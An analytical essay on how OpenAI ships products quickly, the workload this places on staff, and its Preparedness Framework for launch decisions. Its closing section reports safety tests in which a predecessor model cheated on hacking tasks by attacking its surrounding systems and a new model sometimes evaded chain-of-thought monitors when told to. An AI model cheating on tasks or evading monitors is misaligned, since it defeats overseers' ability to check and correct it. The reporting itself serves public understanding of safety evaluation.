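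His dates for these months all seem to be about a month late. Besides misdating the subscription, he puts GPT-4 in April, while Gergely's list has it in March. He also says work on Plus started in February, but a January start fits his statement that he turned to keeping ChatGPT usable as soon as the holiday freeze on code changes ended. Even the corrected dates don't show whether the team met its goal, since a January start and a February launch could be days or several weeks apart.

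OpenAI also set the price quickly. Turley posted a Google Form to the company's server on Discord, a chat service, with the four questions of the Van Westendorp survey, a standard pricing method. Respondents give the prices at which a product would seem suspiciously cheap, a bargain, expensive and too expensive to consider. After some debate about charging slightly more, OpenAI used the answers to settle on $20 a month. People who join a company's Discord server are enthusiasts, so their answers are a poor guide to what the public will pay, but other AI companies copied the price. Turley has wondered publicly whether his form cost the industry a lot of money.

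According to Bogdonoff, Plus reached $100 million in annualized revenue within days. At $20 a month, that requires about 417,000 subscribers, or about 0.4% of the people who used ChatGPT that January. The revenue figure is plausible, but "within days" relies on Bogdonoff's memory, which was wrong about the launch date.

### Codex, 2025

Codex is a better test of OpenAI's methods, because the company meant it to last. In the fall of 2024, OpenAI declared building an "autonomous software engineer" one of its main goals for the next year. *How Codex is built* (Gergely, 2026) reports that the goal came from Brockman and Altman. By then, engineers had built several prototypes or were about to. Thibault Sottiaux, who later led the team, told the newsletter Cerebral Valley that he was working on his own prototypes around the end of 2024. He also said that new staff join a sprint immediately and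 that the work is "hectic and chaotic".

Two teams then split the problem. One built a tool that works alongside an engineer in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, and OpenAI released it in April 2025. The other built a version that works by itself on OpenAI's servers, which launched inside ChatGPT on 16 May. French-Owen, who worked on the second, wrote that its sprint began with a slightly chaotic merger of two teams. The merger probably didn't involve the terminal team, since its tool came out separately and remained a distinct product.

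In the cloud version of Codex, a user connects a code repository and describes a task, such as a bug to fix. Codex starts a container, an isolated computer environment on OpenAI's servers, and loads a copy of the code into it. The model reads files, edits them and runs tests, sometimes for half an hour. It then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the user can inspect and either merge into the real code or reject.

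To launch Codex, the team needed a container system, an interface in ChatGPT and a suitable model. OpenAI's o3 was already very good at programming contests, but professional engineers would not accept its code without changes. Hanson Wang, one of the researchers, explained in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team* that they gave o3 further reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, to teach it to match the style of existing code, test its changes and describe them properly. The resulting model was codex-1.

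The model also needed realistic code to practice on, which was hard to produce. Alexander Embiricos, the product lead, had come from a startup that OpenAI bought. Wang once looked through that startup's code and asked him where the tests were, but there were none. The researchers had to create many practice environments as messy as real companies' code. They ran these on the same container system that customers would use, so training conditions matched those in actual use.

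The team of about 17 worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and most weekends. French-Owen's day began at 5:30, when his newborn woke, and he was back in the office at 7. "We all pushed hard as a team, because every week counted," he wrote, as quoted in Gizmodo's *An Engineer's Diary Reveals the Human Cost*.

According to Embiricos, an animation was still broken at 1 a.m. on launch day, after hours of trying to fix it. The team considered launching without it, but an engineer pasted a description of the bug into Codex four times, and one attempt fixed it. Five people then stayed until 4 a.m. to deploy ChatGPT's main server program, and the announcement went out at 8. A faulty animation can't do much harm, but engineers were still changing the product within hours of its release.

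Even so, Codex went through more user testing than ChatGPT apparently did. OpenAI gave an early version to a group of testers, and many didn't find it very useful. The staff found that testers were giving it one task and waiting for a perfect answer, while OpenAI's own engineers started many tasks at once and kept whatever worked. The team changed the introduction for new users to encourage the engineers' approach.

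Within 53 days of launch, Codex had produced more than 630,000 public pull requests, or nearly 12,000 a day. That shows very fast adoption, but it is weaker evidence of quality, because a pull request is only a proposal and the count leaves out private code and attempts that users discarded. Entrepreneur misreported the figure as 630,000 engineers.

Codex took seven weeks from the first line of code to launch, and six to eight months from when the company set its goal, not counting the training of o3. Seven weeks is still extraordinarily fast, but I would treat it as the time OpenAI needs to turn a working idea into a product once it has assigned people to it.

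### What the speed depended on

Embiricos said that one of his favorite things about OpenAI was "how willing we are to cut scope and just launch things quickly." The terminal and cloud versions of Codex did not work together at launch, for instance, and the team planned to connect them later. But cutting scope doesn't fully explain the speed, since any company can do that and few others could have launched Codex in seven weeks.

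**Experience.** Morikawa listed the concentration of talented people among the reasons for ChatGPT's pace. On the 17-person Codex team, French-Owen had co-founded Segment, and Embiricos and Wang had both worked at startups, so several members had launched products before and needed little direction. Two engineers came over from the ChatGPT team the day after Codex asked for them, and they brought knowledge of OpenAI's code that outsiders would have needed weeks to learn. French-Owen wrote that much of that code had developed around chat messages and conversations, and that you ignore this "at your own peril".

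Projects needed few approvals. Each had one owner, and nobody had to wait for a planning committee. Turley's role included pushing the pace. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, told Rachitsky to ask Turley about the question "Is it maximally accelerated?" Turley explained that he likes to cut straight to "Why can't we do this now?" That question is useful when the obstacle is habit or an unnecessary meeting, but it also means that whoever wants to wait has to justify the delay, and they may have only a vague worry to offer.

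OpenAI already had an audience for new products. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by August 2025, and French-Owen credited much of Codex's quick uptake to its place in the ChatGPT sidebar. A startup with an equally good coding agent would have had to find customers and build its own accounts and billing. The desktop version of Codex had the same advantage in February 2026, along with a Super Bowl advertisement, and people downloaded it more than a million times in its first week.

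A large audience is also a reason for caution, because a product that OpenAI opens to everyone may have a million users before the team finds its first serious fault.

### Releasing a little at a time

OpenAI's engineers deal with this by releasing incrementally. They launch small changes, or launch to a few people first, and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. Morikawa named "uncoupled, incremental releases" as one of his six reasons for ChatGPT's speed. "Uncoupled" seems to mean that one feature doesn't have to wait for another.

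Gergely's list of ChatGPT's first-year releases shows how this looked from outside. Web browsing went into beta, a public trial, in May 2023 and left beta in October. Code interpreter, which let the model run programs, started as a beta in July. In September OpenAI began a trial of ChatGPT in ten languages, at an even earlier stage of development. Each feature was incomplete at launch, and users got something new almost every month.

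By 2026 the Codex team was working much faster, releasing up to three or four new versions a day to colleagues and one to the public every few days. The desktop app started as an internal experiment. In Every's *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent*, Andrew Ambrosino, an engineer on the app, said the team had resolved not to release it unless its own members loved using it for all their work. Researchers took to it early and improvised a way to connect it to the remote computers they work on. Sottiaux said he and his colleagues decided to release it publicly only once they saw how popular it was inside the company.

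Colleagues are convenient testers and complain quickly, but they don't use products the way other people do, as the Codex team had learned from its testers a year earlier. An internal trial can show that software holds up under heavy use by experts, but it is much less useful for predicting how a novice might misread the software or a scammer might abuse it.

OpenAI also called ChatGPT and Codex "research previews". Embiricos described Codex as "a thought experiment" and said its interface was far from final. The label accurately describes a product's state, but it doesn't limit how many people use it, and ChatGPT reached a million users within five days. Trials like the one for browsing offer more protection than a label if the company opens them to only some users.

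Turley argues that with AI "you won't know what to polish until after you ship." This is a strong argument for releasing a rough interface early, but a weaker one for faults that hurt people, because the team then learns about them from the people they hurt. Whether OpenAI treats harmful faults differently from rough interfaces depends on its safety review, which is separate from the engineering work described here.

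### Coding agents and the review bottleneck

Codex changed how OpenAI builds its products, including Codex itself. *Building and Scaling Codex*, a summary by the software vendor ZenML, gives the example of the Android version of Sora, OpenAI's video app. Two or three engineers did most of the work with Codex, launching the app internally in 18 days and publicly ten days later. They had a big head start because Codex could study the existing iPhone version and plan the conversion. Sottiaux said that small teams had also used agents to produce whole parts of Atlas, OpenAI's web browser.

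The Codex team estimated in February 2026 that Codex had written more than 90% of the desktop app's code. Sottiaux told Gergely that a typical engineer on the team ran four to eight agents at once, so one might be reviewing code while another built a feature.

The only outside measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group, which studied 41 core contributors to Codex's public repository. It asked language models to estimate how long each accepted pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributor-days (one person's work on one day) contained more than 24 hours of work by this estimate, up from 2% a year before. Epoch warns that the estimates are an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less, or different things. We also learn little about the other 92% of days. The increase still supports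 what OpenAI's managers say, but it can't confirm Choudhry's claim of tenfold gains.

Someone still has to check code that is written this quickly. Sottiaux told Software Engineering Daily, in an interview published in January 2026, that writing code was "almost maybe solved" and that the bottleneck was moving to review, deployment and planning. A month later he told Every that the Codex team could produce a whole feature quickly, but that a person still needed a lot of time to click through it and check that every button worked. Some of his colleagues complained that there was "too much code to review", and Ambrosino said he was one of them. Engineers now review the code their own agents write as well as the code their colleagues submit.

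OpenAI has responded mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The Codex team trained a special model for this, and it starts automatically when an engineer marks a change as ready for review. According to Sottiaux, about nine in ten of its comments point to a real issue, which he thinks is as good as human reviewers or slightly better. That figure doesn't measure how many faults the model misses, which matters more if engineers rely on it as a safety net, which is what Sottiaux called it.

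Some checking also now happens after release. Several members of the Codex team use an automated task that reviews the changes they made the previous day, checks monitoring data for problems and tries to fix any bug before anyone notices it. Sottiaux has another that opens a random file several times a day and looks for subtle mistakes. These tasks catch errors that a tired human reviewer would probably have missed, but some will already have reached users.

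*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a five-month experiment in which three OpenAI engineers, later seven, built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote about a million lines, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimated that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

Lopopolo's account is also the clearest about which steps the engineers dropped:

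- People may review a change before it goes in, but they don't have to. Other agents do nearly all of the reviewing.
- Very few checks can block a change. When an automated test fails intermittently, the team often just runs it again later.
- Agents frequently merge their own work.

In exchange, the team set strict rules for how parts of the program may depend on each other, and automated tools reject any change that breaks those rules. Lopopolo wrote that most teams would put off this kind of structure until they had hundreds of engineers. The team also let Codex run the app, reproduce a bug and record a video of the fix. Quality still slipped at first, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop" until they wrote their standards down as rules and had agents do the cleaning.

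Lopopolo defended the loose checks by arguing that "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but added that they would be irresponsible for a team producing less code. Ojstersek reported the same belief on the Codex team, where people make decisions quickly because Codex can help fix their mistakes. This is reasonable for a tool used by a few hundred colleagues, where a bad change can be reversed the same day. But repairing the code, however quickly, can't undo a leak of customers' data. Lopopolo warned readers not to assume that the method would work elsewhere without a similar investment, and did not claim to know how such a codebase would hold up over years.

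The Codex team did not expect this to happen so soon. Shortly after the 2025 launch, Wang said people would need to review code "for the foreseeable future", partly because early users had to learn when to trust the agent. Embiricos said the team would not try to change the custom of one person reviewing another's work, at least for now, and that he didn't know how review would eventually keep up. Lopopolo's team started its experiment that August.

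Deployment has been slower to change. Sottiaux told Software Engineering Daily that agents can write code in a sandbox, which contains their mistakes, but must act on the live service to release software or answer alerts. He said that how to do this safely is still an open question.

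## What did the pace demand of the staff?

When ChatGPT became popular overnight, OpenAI couldn't rent more servers within minutes, as an ordinary website usually can. A fairly small group at the company spent much of its time in ChatGPT's first year keeping the product running despite the shortage.

### Why ChatGPT is hard to keep running

Evan Morikawa explained the problem in *Scaling ChatGPT*, a second interview with the newsletter writer Gergely Orosz. ChatGPT writes an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token takes calculations with hundreds of billions of numbers. Only GPUs, the specialized chips that Nvidia and a few others sell, do this fast enough to be useful.

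The work also grows with the length of a conversation, because the model relates every token to all the others. Morikawa roughly estimated 10,000 operations for the 100th token and a million for the 1,000th. To avoid repeating calculations, OpenAI keeps earlier results in the GPU's memory, which is very fast but small and mostly taken up by the model. When the memory fills, the system deletes the results of inactive conversations, and if one of those users comes back, the GPU has to process the whole conversation again. A busy hour can therefore increase the work per message as well as the number of messages.

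The engineers' first dashboard also misled them, because it showed whether a GPU was calculating but not whether it was about to run out of memory. They needed time to find better measures, and the bottleneck kept changing, since summarizing a long essay strains a GPU differently from writing one.

OpenAI also had no spare GPUs. It took them wherever its supplier, Microsoft, had them, so what Morikawa called "our tiny team" ran systems around the world from the first day. He said the "at capacity" message users saw was true.

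### The daily surge of early 2023

In the essay that New Savanna excerpts, Bogdonoff wrote that at the start of 2023 ChatGPT was down for hours every day as working hours moved around the world. Traffic peaked early in the morning in San Francisco, when Asia, Europe and both coasts of the United States were online together. Staff spent the hours before and after each peak on anything that might ease the next one. They moved databases, improved their monitoring, stored common results for reuse and set rules for handling traffic.

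He credited this to "a surprisingly small number of people", although he also wrote that keeping ChatGPT online occupied infrastructure, research, product and customer support staff. Both could be true if the whole company reorganized around the problem but only a few people knew how to fix a failing database.

Everyone assumed that the first rush would settle, but it grew week after week. Bogdonoff had joined the ChatGPT team to find ways to collect useful data from users, which he thought could greatly improve the models. In January he set that aside to do whatever would keep the service usable, and he called the next year "a blur".

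### The Images launch of 2025

Two years later OpenAI had far more engineers and computers, but a launch still overwhelmed its plans. On 25 March 2025, after five other releases that month, it added a new image generator to ChatGPT. Orosz (2025) interviewed Choudhry and Srinivas Narayanan, then a vice president of engineering, about what happened next in *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images*.

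OpenAI planned to give the image feature to paying subscribers first and to everyone else later that day. Subscribers used it so heavily that the company delayed the free version, then began releasing it gradually on 27 March. It became a craze in India, where the cricketer Sachin Tendulkar shared a picture in the style of the Japanese animation studio Studio Ghibli. On 31 March, a million people signed up in one hour. In the first week, 100 million new users joined and ChatGPT produced 700 million images, or more than 1,100 a second on average. Most of the engineering teams at first assumed that the growth figures were measurement errors, according to a quotation in Willison (2025).

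The original design made things worse. Once ChatGPT started generating an image, it had to finish, using GPU capacity and memory the whole time. It couldn't defer requests until traffic fell. On the first or second night, the team decided to build a version that could, and did so "over a few days and nights" while other engineers kept the existing one running. When traffic was too high, the new system queued free users' requests and generated the images as capacity became available.

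This follows the ChatGPT team's rule of thumb that it is better to let people in slowly than to turn them away. Responses slowed at the peak, and OpenAI limited how many images people could make, but the site never went down completely. That was a big improvement on early 2023. Much of the improvement came from months of dull work beforehand, in which engineers separated OpenAI's systems so that one could fail without the others, and tested them under heavy loads.

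ChatGPT still shared a database and some computer clusters with other products, and the team had to rush to finish separating them during the emergency. Another group formed on the spot and worked through the night to find wasteful database requests. Narayanan said that a fast-moving company can easily accumulate unoptimized code. That speed had created some of the night work, though Narayanan, who was describing a success, did not say so.

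### The outage of 11 December 2024

On 11 December 2024, all of OpenAI's services failed or ran badly for more than four hours, according to the company's own report, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024). This was its worst documented failure of that period, and it did not come from a popular product.

The cause was an attempt to make the systems more reliable. OpenAI runs its computers in hundreds of clusters, each controlled by software called Kubernetes. Engineers installed a new tool to gather detailed measurements from Kubernetes. The tool made every computer in a cluster send Kubernetes demanding requests, which took more computing work as the cluster grew. In the largest clusters, thousands of computers did this at once and overwhelmed Kubernetes. Programs then lost the directory they use to find one another.

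OpenAI had tried the tool on a test cluster the day before and found nothing wrong, because the fault appeared only in clusters above a certain size. The computers kept temporary copies of the directory, which hid the fault for up to 20 minutes. The installation started at 2:51 p.m. Alerts reached engineers at 3:13, and they had found the cause by 3:16, but the installation still finished in every cluster at 3:20. They could not simply remove the tool, because removing it required the overloaded software. They tried three ways to regain access at the same time, and the last cluster recovered at 7:38.

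Haste in the rollout contributed to the outage, whether or not anyone was under pressure to finish that afternoon. The engineers changed every cluster in 29 minutes, without checks that would have shown the control software failing. OpenAI's first promise afterwards was to make such changes in stages and monitor the clusters' health at each stage. Its report rules out a recent launch as the cause, and the timeline supports that, even though the company was releasing something new every working day that month for a campaign it called "12 days of Shipmas".

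The outage also shows a limit to Lopopolo's later argument that corrections take little effort. Engineers identified a simple fix within minutes, but they were locked out of the system that needed it.

### Who is on call?

At most software companies, the engineers who build a service take turns being on call, which means they must respond at any hour when it fails or raises an alert. OpenAI probably does something similar, since one of the three engineering principles Willison listed is to take full responsibility for products "end-to-end". Another is "Ship relentlessly", which means not waiting for perfect conditions. Engineers who follow both principles will launch products before everything is ready and then be responsible for what breaks.

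There is little evidence about the ordinary workload. Bogdonoff described surges, and OpenAI's outage report says only that alerts notified "engineers". Neither says how many people share an on-call rota, how long a shift lasts, how often an alert wakes someone, or whether that person gets the next day off. Those details would show whether the strain is constant or comes in bursts.

The emergencies suggest what on-call work displaces. Bogdonoff gave up a research-oriented project, and the Images engineers stopped whatever they had planned for that week. During the Images launch, engineers formed groups on their own initiative, much as they start projects. This gets extra help to a problem quickly, but volunteers don't appear on the official schedule, so a manager who looked only at that could easily underestimate how tired the most willing people were.

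### Hours and the week off

A former technical employee who left OpenAI in 2025 told the BBC they had worked at least 70 hours in most weeks, according to TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs harder* (2026). They went in on weekends to catch up or "make sure things aren't broken", and described regular "crisis meetings" and "super cut-throat" performance reviews that could end in sudden layoffs. Some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said big development pushes could mean working more than 90 hours a week for weeks at a time. OpenAI did not answer the BBC's request for comment.

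The anonymous witness also said that OpenAI never tried a four-day week. The company encouraged other businesses to experiment with one in 2026, but the witness had left by then, so the contrast is a little unfair.

The 80-hour figure is more common in the press but less well supported. Firstpost, drawing on WIRED, reported that many OpenAI staff had worked 80-hour weeks for months before the company's summer break in 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Shuts Down for a Week* (2025), which also drew on WIRED, called 80 hours the baseline for researchers at the top AI laboratories. An 80-hour week is more than 11 hours a day with no day off. French-Owen's hours during the Codex sprint would add up to at least that, but he was describing seven exceptional weeks. The safest estimate is probably 70 hours in a normal week and more in a sprint, at least for technical staff on urgent projects. These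 reports barely cover finance or legal staff.

Long hours aren't unique to OpenAI. Orosz wrote in *The Pulse #142* (August 2025) that weeks of 80 hours or more, including weekends, were becoming normal across AI startups. The former OpenAI employee now works 50 to 60 hours a week at one of those startups, except during sprints.

In early July 2025 OpenAI closed for a week so that staff could recover. Executives kept working, and TechRepublic's *'Not Sitting Idly By'* reported that most operations paused. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so some engineers presumably stayed on call, but it isn't clear who they were or whether they got a week off later.

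Observers disagreed about the reason for the break. Meta was recruiting OpenAI's researchers with very large offers, and Mark Chen told staff it felt as though someone had broken into the company's home. Gizmodo called the week a "strategic retreat" and denied that it had anything to do with wellness. It had earlier guessed that OpenAI wanted everyone offline together so that recruiters could not target tired people individually. But according to TechRepublic, OpenAI's leaders warned in the same memo that Meta might use the week to approach staff and speed up negotiations. If recruiters had been its only concern, OpenAI would probably not have sent everyone home. More likely, people were exhausted, and Meta's offers made their exhaustion riskier to ignore.

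Senior people pushed themselves as well. Fidji Simo took several weeks of medical leave in April 2026 after a relapse of a chronic illness that affects the heart rate and circulation. In a memo quoted in Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026), she told staff that she had postponed medical tests and new therapies for her entire time at OpenAI to stay focused. She already had the illness, and she did not blame the job for the relapse in the memo. But an executive who puts off medical care for work may make it harder for the people below her to take a day off.

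### The "code red" of December 2025

Five months after the week off, Altman asked staff for another burst of effort. In a memo of 1 December 2025, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Google had released Gemini 3 two weeks earlier. Altman postponed work on advertising, shopping agents, health tools and an assistant called Pulse. He also set up a daily call for the people working on ChatGPT and encouraged teams to lend each other staff, according to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' As Google Catches Up In AI Race*. The improvements he wanted included speed and reliability, so the people who keep the service running were heavily involved.

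OpenAI planned for the code red to last eight weeks. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges*, inferred from the memo that staff might have to cancel their winter plans. A later article, *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025), weakens that inference. It reported that this code red was longer than earlier ones because of the holidays, which suggests that OpenAI had allowed for people being away. It also compared the code red with Facebook's "lockdowns", when employees put their personal lives on hold for marathon work sessions, but gave no evidence that OpenAI asked for the same.

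The alert may have made work easier for some people. Simo said its purpose was to show the company what it could stop doing. One employee who worked on ChatGPT and the coding products told Kahn and colleagues that staff had been getting distracted, and that "for us working on ChatGPT, it's good", though an employee on a postponed project might have answered differently.

OpenAI had declared code reds before, over the Chinese company DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude. Briefly's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has gone 'code red' multiple times* quotes a podcast in which Altman said he expects them "once maybe twice a year for a long time". Two alerts as long as this one would take up 16 weeks, nearly a third of the year, though most would presumably be shorter. Because the alerts recur, staff can plan for them but can't treat them as a one-time sacrifice.

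### Staff who wanted the intensity

Many of these people could easily have worked elsewhere. Brendan Gregg had 26 interviews and meetings with AI companies before he chose OpenAI, and pace was part of the attraction. In a post as he started the job in February 2026, he wrote, "Do anything, do it at scale, and do it today," and said no area seemed too difficult to change. The work reminded him of Netflix, where he had also enjoyed fast-changing code and freedom for engineers. He said nobody had asked him to write the post.

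Gregg's job may also reduce the strain on others. He works from Sydney on making ChatGPT run faster and more cheaply, which gets more out of the GPUs OpenAI already has. He is also awake for much of the Californian night. Companies often spread on-call duty across time zones to avoid waking engineers at night, but Gregg doesn't say whether his team does.

Some staff also sounded proud of the hard periods they had worked through. Choudhry called the Images launch the craziest of his career, which included scaling Facebook's video service to five billion daily views. Narayanan said the launch became special to him when his family in India started sharing old photographs that ChatGPT had redrawn. Cheng Lu, an engineer, publicly lamented losing colleagues to Meta in June 2025 and called them "talented and hardcore".

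Both men who spoke about Images were managers, and Lu later deleted his post. French-Owen had already left OpenAI when he gave his account, and he still remembered the Codex sprint with pleasure. The former employee who spoke to the BBC left for a job with shorter hours. French-Owen could choose his project and saw it succeed within weeks, while the former employee remembered spending weekends checking that nothing had broken. That difference in the work may explain their views better than the number of hours does.

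## What checks is a launch meant to pass?

The engineers in these accounts could get a product to millions of people within weeks, but someone else is supposed to decide whether its model is too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the formal process for that decision, including the tests, reports and chain of command. It is the second version of a document the company first published in December 2023.

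The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A High model makes a known kind of disaster much more likely, for instance by helping someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, such as a dangerous pathogen that an expert could not have designed alone. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development.

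GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example to follow through the process. It was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, because of its hacking ability.

### Which launches need the full process

OpenAI applies the framework to four kinds of launch:

- any frontier model, meaning one of its most capable, that it plans to release outside the company
- an AI agent that goes substantially beyond what earlier systems could do, even if only staff will use it
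- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or adding major features, if this makes the earlier test report out of date
- a small update, or a smaller model derived from a larger one, that turns out to be unexpectedly more capable

Most of what the product teams ship isn't on any of these lists. A redesigned menu or one of the Codex team's daily versions presumably needs only ordinary engineering checks. A new model may need the full process even if the menu stays the same. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

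The last item is the weakest, because a small update gets thorough testing only if someone first suspects that it is much more capable. If OpenAI has found a model to be below High, versions it fine-tunes from that model will "ordinarily" need no extra safety measures. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to this when the revision came out, writing that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the document (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

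The meaning of "frontier" can also be disputed. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that week without a safety report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Goldman and Kahn that AI companies had used technical definitions of the word as an excuse not to publish their evaluations.

### Testing what the model can do

OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. For each test, it sets in advance the score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold. It tests a version that almost never refuses, at the strongest settings and with the best available tools, because a determined attacker would look for ways around the refusals.

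Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra's training data had included some of the test material, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra did much better on the new test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws.

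Experts can then carry out what OpenAI calls deep dives, which include red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organizations. When experts tested Astra on a well-protected browser, it built an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had said on 7 August only that it could not rule out the Critical level, but after the further tests it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

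OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than relying on a single score. This is sensible, since a test can be faulty, but it also gives the company room to discount a bad result. Deep dives are optional unless the Safety Advisory Group asks for one, and OpenAI promises outside testing only "when available and feasible".

Outside testers got more access late in 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate the company's models and safeguards on site. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approved of the four but argued that the pilot fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

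It has also become less clear who inside OpenAI does this work. In the first version of the framework, OpenAI gave the evaluations, forecasts and regular reports to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded this team at the end of July 2026 and divided its duties among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that neither side disputes that responsibility is divided by subject. It is unclear whether anyone below Jain still sees all the evidence on a model together.

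The testers can't stop a launch themselves. They send their results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. One newer check seems able to hold a model back directly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, lists a "blocking" alignment evaluation that comes before staff can use a model internally, but does not say who could waive the result.

### Safeguards and the people who judge them

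If a model reaches a threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways severe harm could happen, match a protection to each, and estimate how well the protections work and how much risk remains. They have to consider both malicious users and models that do harm without being asked.

For Astra, OpenAI tested the first danger with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's rules. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. About one in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so OpenAI also uses automated filters and monitors suspicious accounts. For the second danger, it gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also at first let only a small group of testers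 use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

The Safety Advisory Group is the first to judge whether this is enough, and there is no figure for how much remaining risk is acceptable. The group can recommend a release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. OpenAI asks the group to make its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

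The group only advises. Final decisions belong to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who has the last word within the group. OpenAI also wrote that its leaders can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The people who have studied the evidence most closely therefore have no power to delay a launch.

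Within this process, only the board of directors can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. But a launch doesn't need approval from either, so this check works only if the committee learns of a problem in time and the board chooses to step in. Neither of OpenAI's two posts about Astra's release mentions the committee or gives the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

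Governments have no formal role in the framework's decisions, but they can slow a launch. Because of security concerns, the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

The last step is publication. For major launches, OpenAI promises to disclose what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, though it may leave out sensitive details. It normally does this in a system card published with the model, so outsiders see the evidence too late to object before the launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the tests and of the group's recommendation.

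The disclosures can still be frank. In the safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working notes that safety monitors read. It also reported that Astra sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to.

### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the company could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and so needed automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still check from time to time that these tests measured the right things. This is a reasonable response to frequent releases, but it means the release schedule helped determine how models were tested.

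OpenAI also dropped persuasion, such as producing effective propaganda, from the risks it measures before a launch. It now handles this risk through usage rules and monitoring for misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive the models were becoming. An unnamed safety researcher outside OpenAI found it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release.

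A third change alarmed critics more. Suppose that a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It admits publicly that it is making the change.
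- Its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause to mean that none of the company's safety promises were fixed. The conditions are stricter than these reactions suggest, and OpenAI would have to announce each use of the clause, which would do some damage to its reputation. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions, and it isn't difficult to have stronger safeguards than a rival with almost none. None of OpenAI's posts about Astra announced that it had used the clause.

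*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models. The revised framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

OpenAI assessed Astra, its first Critical model, without the updated framework it had expected to have. On 18 August 2026, it announced stricter training rules in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* and said it would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it declared Astra both Critical and safe enough to release, judging it against safeguards it had strengthened over the previous several weeks. At the end of September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still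 working on a framework for the written safety arguments it now wants before a major training run continues.

### Rules that answer to the law

OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework voluntarily and can rewrite it, but parts of the process now have a legal basis. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and with the code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. The company said the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

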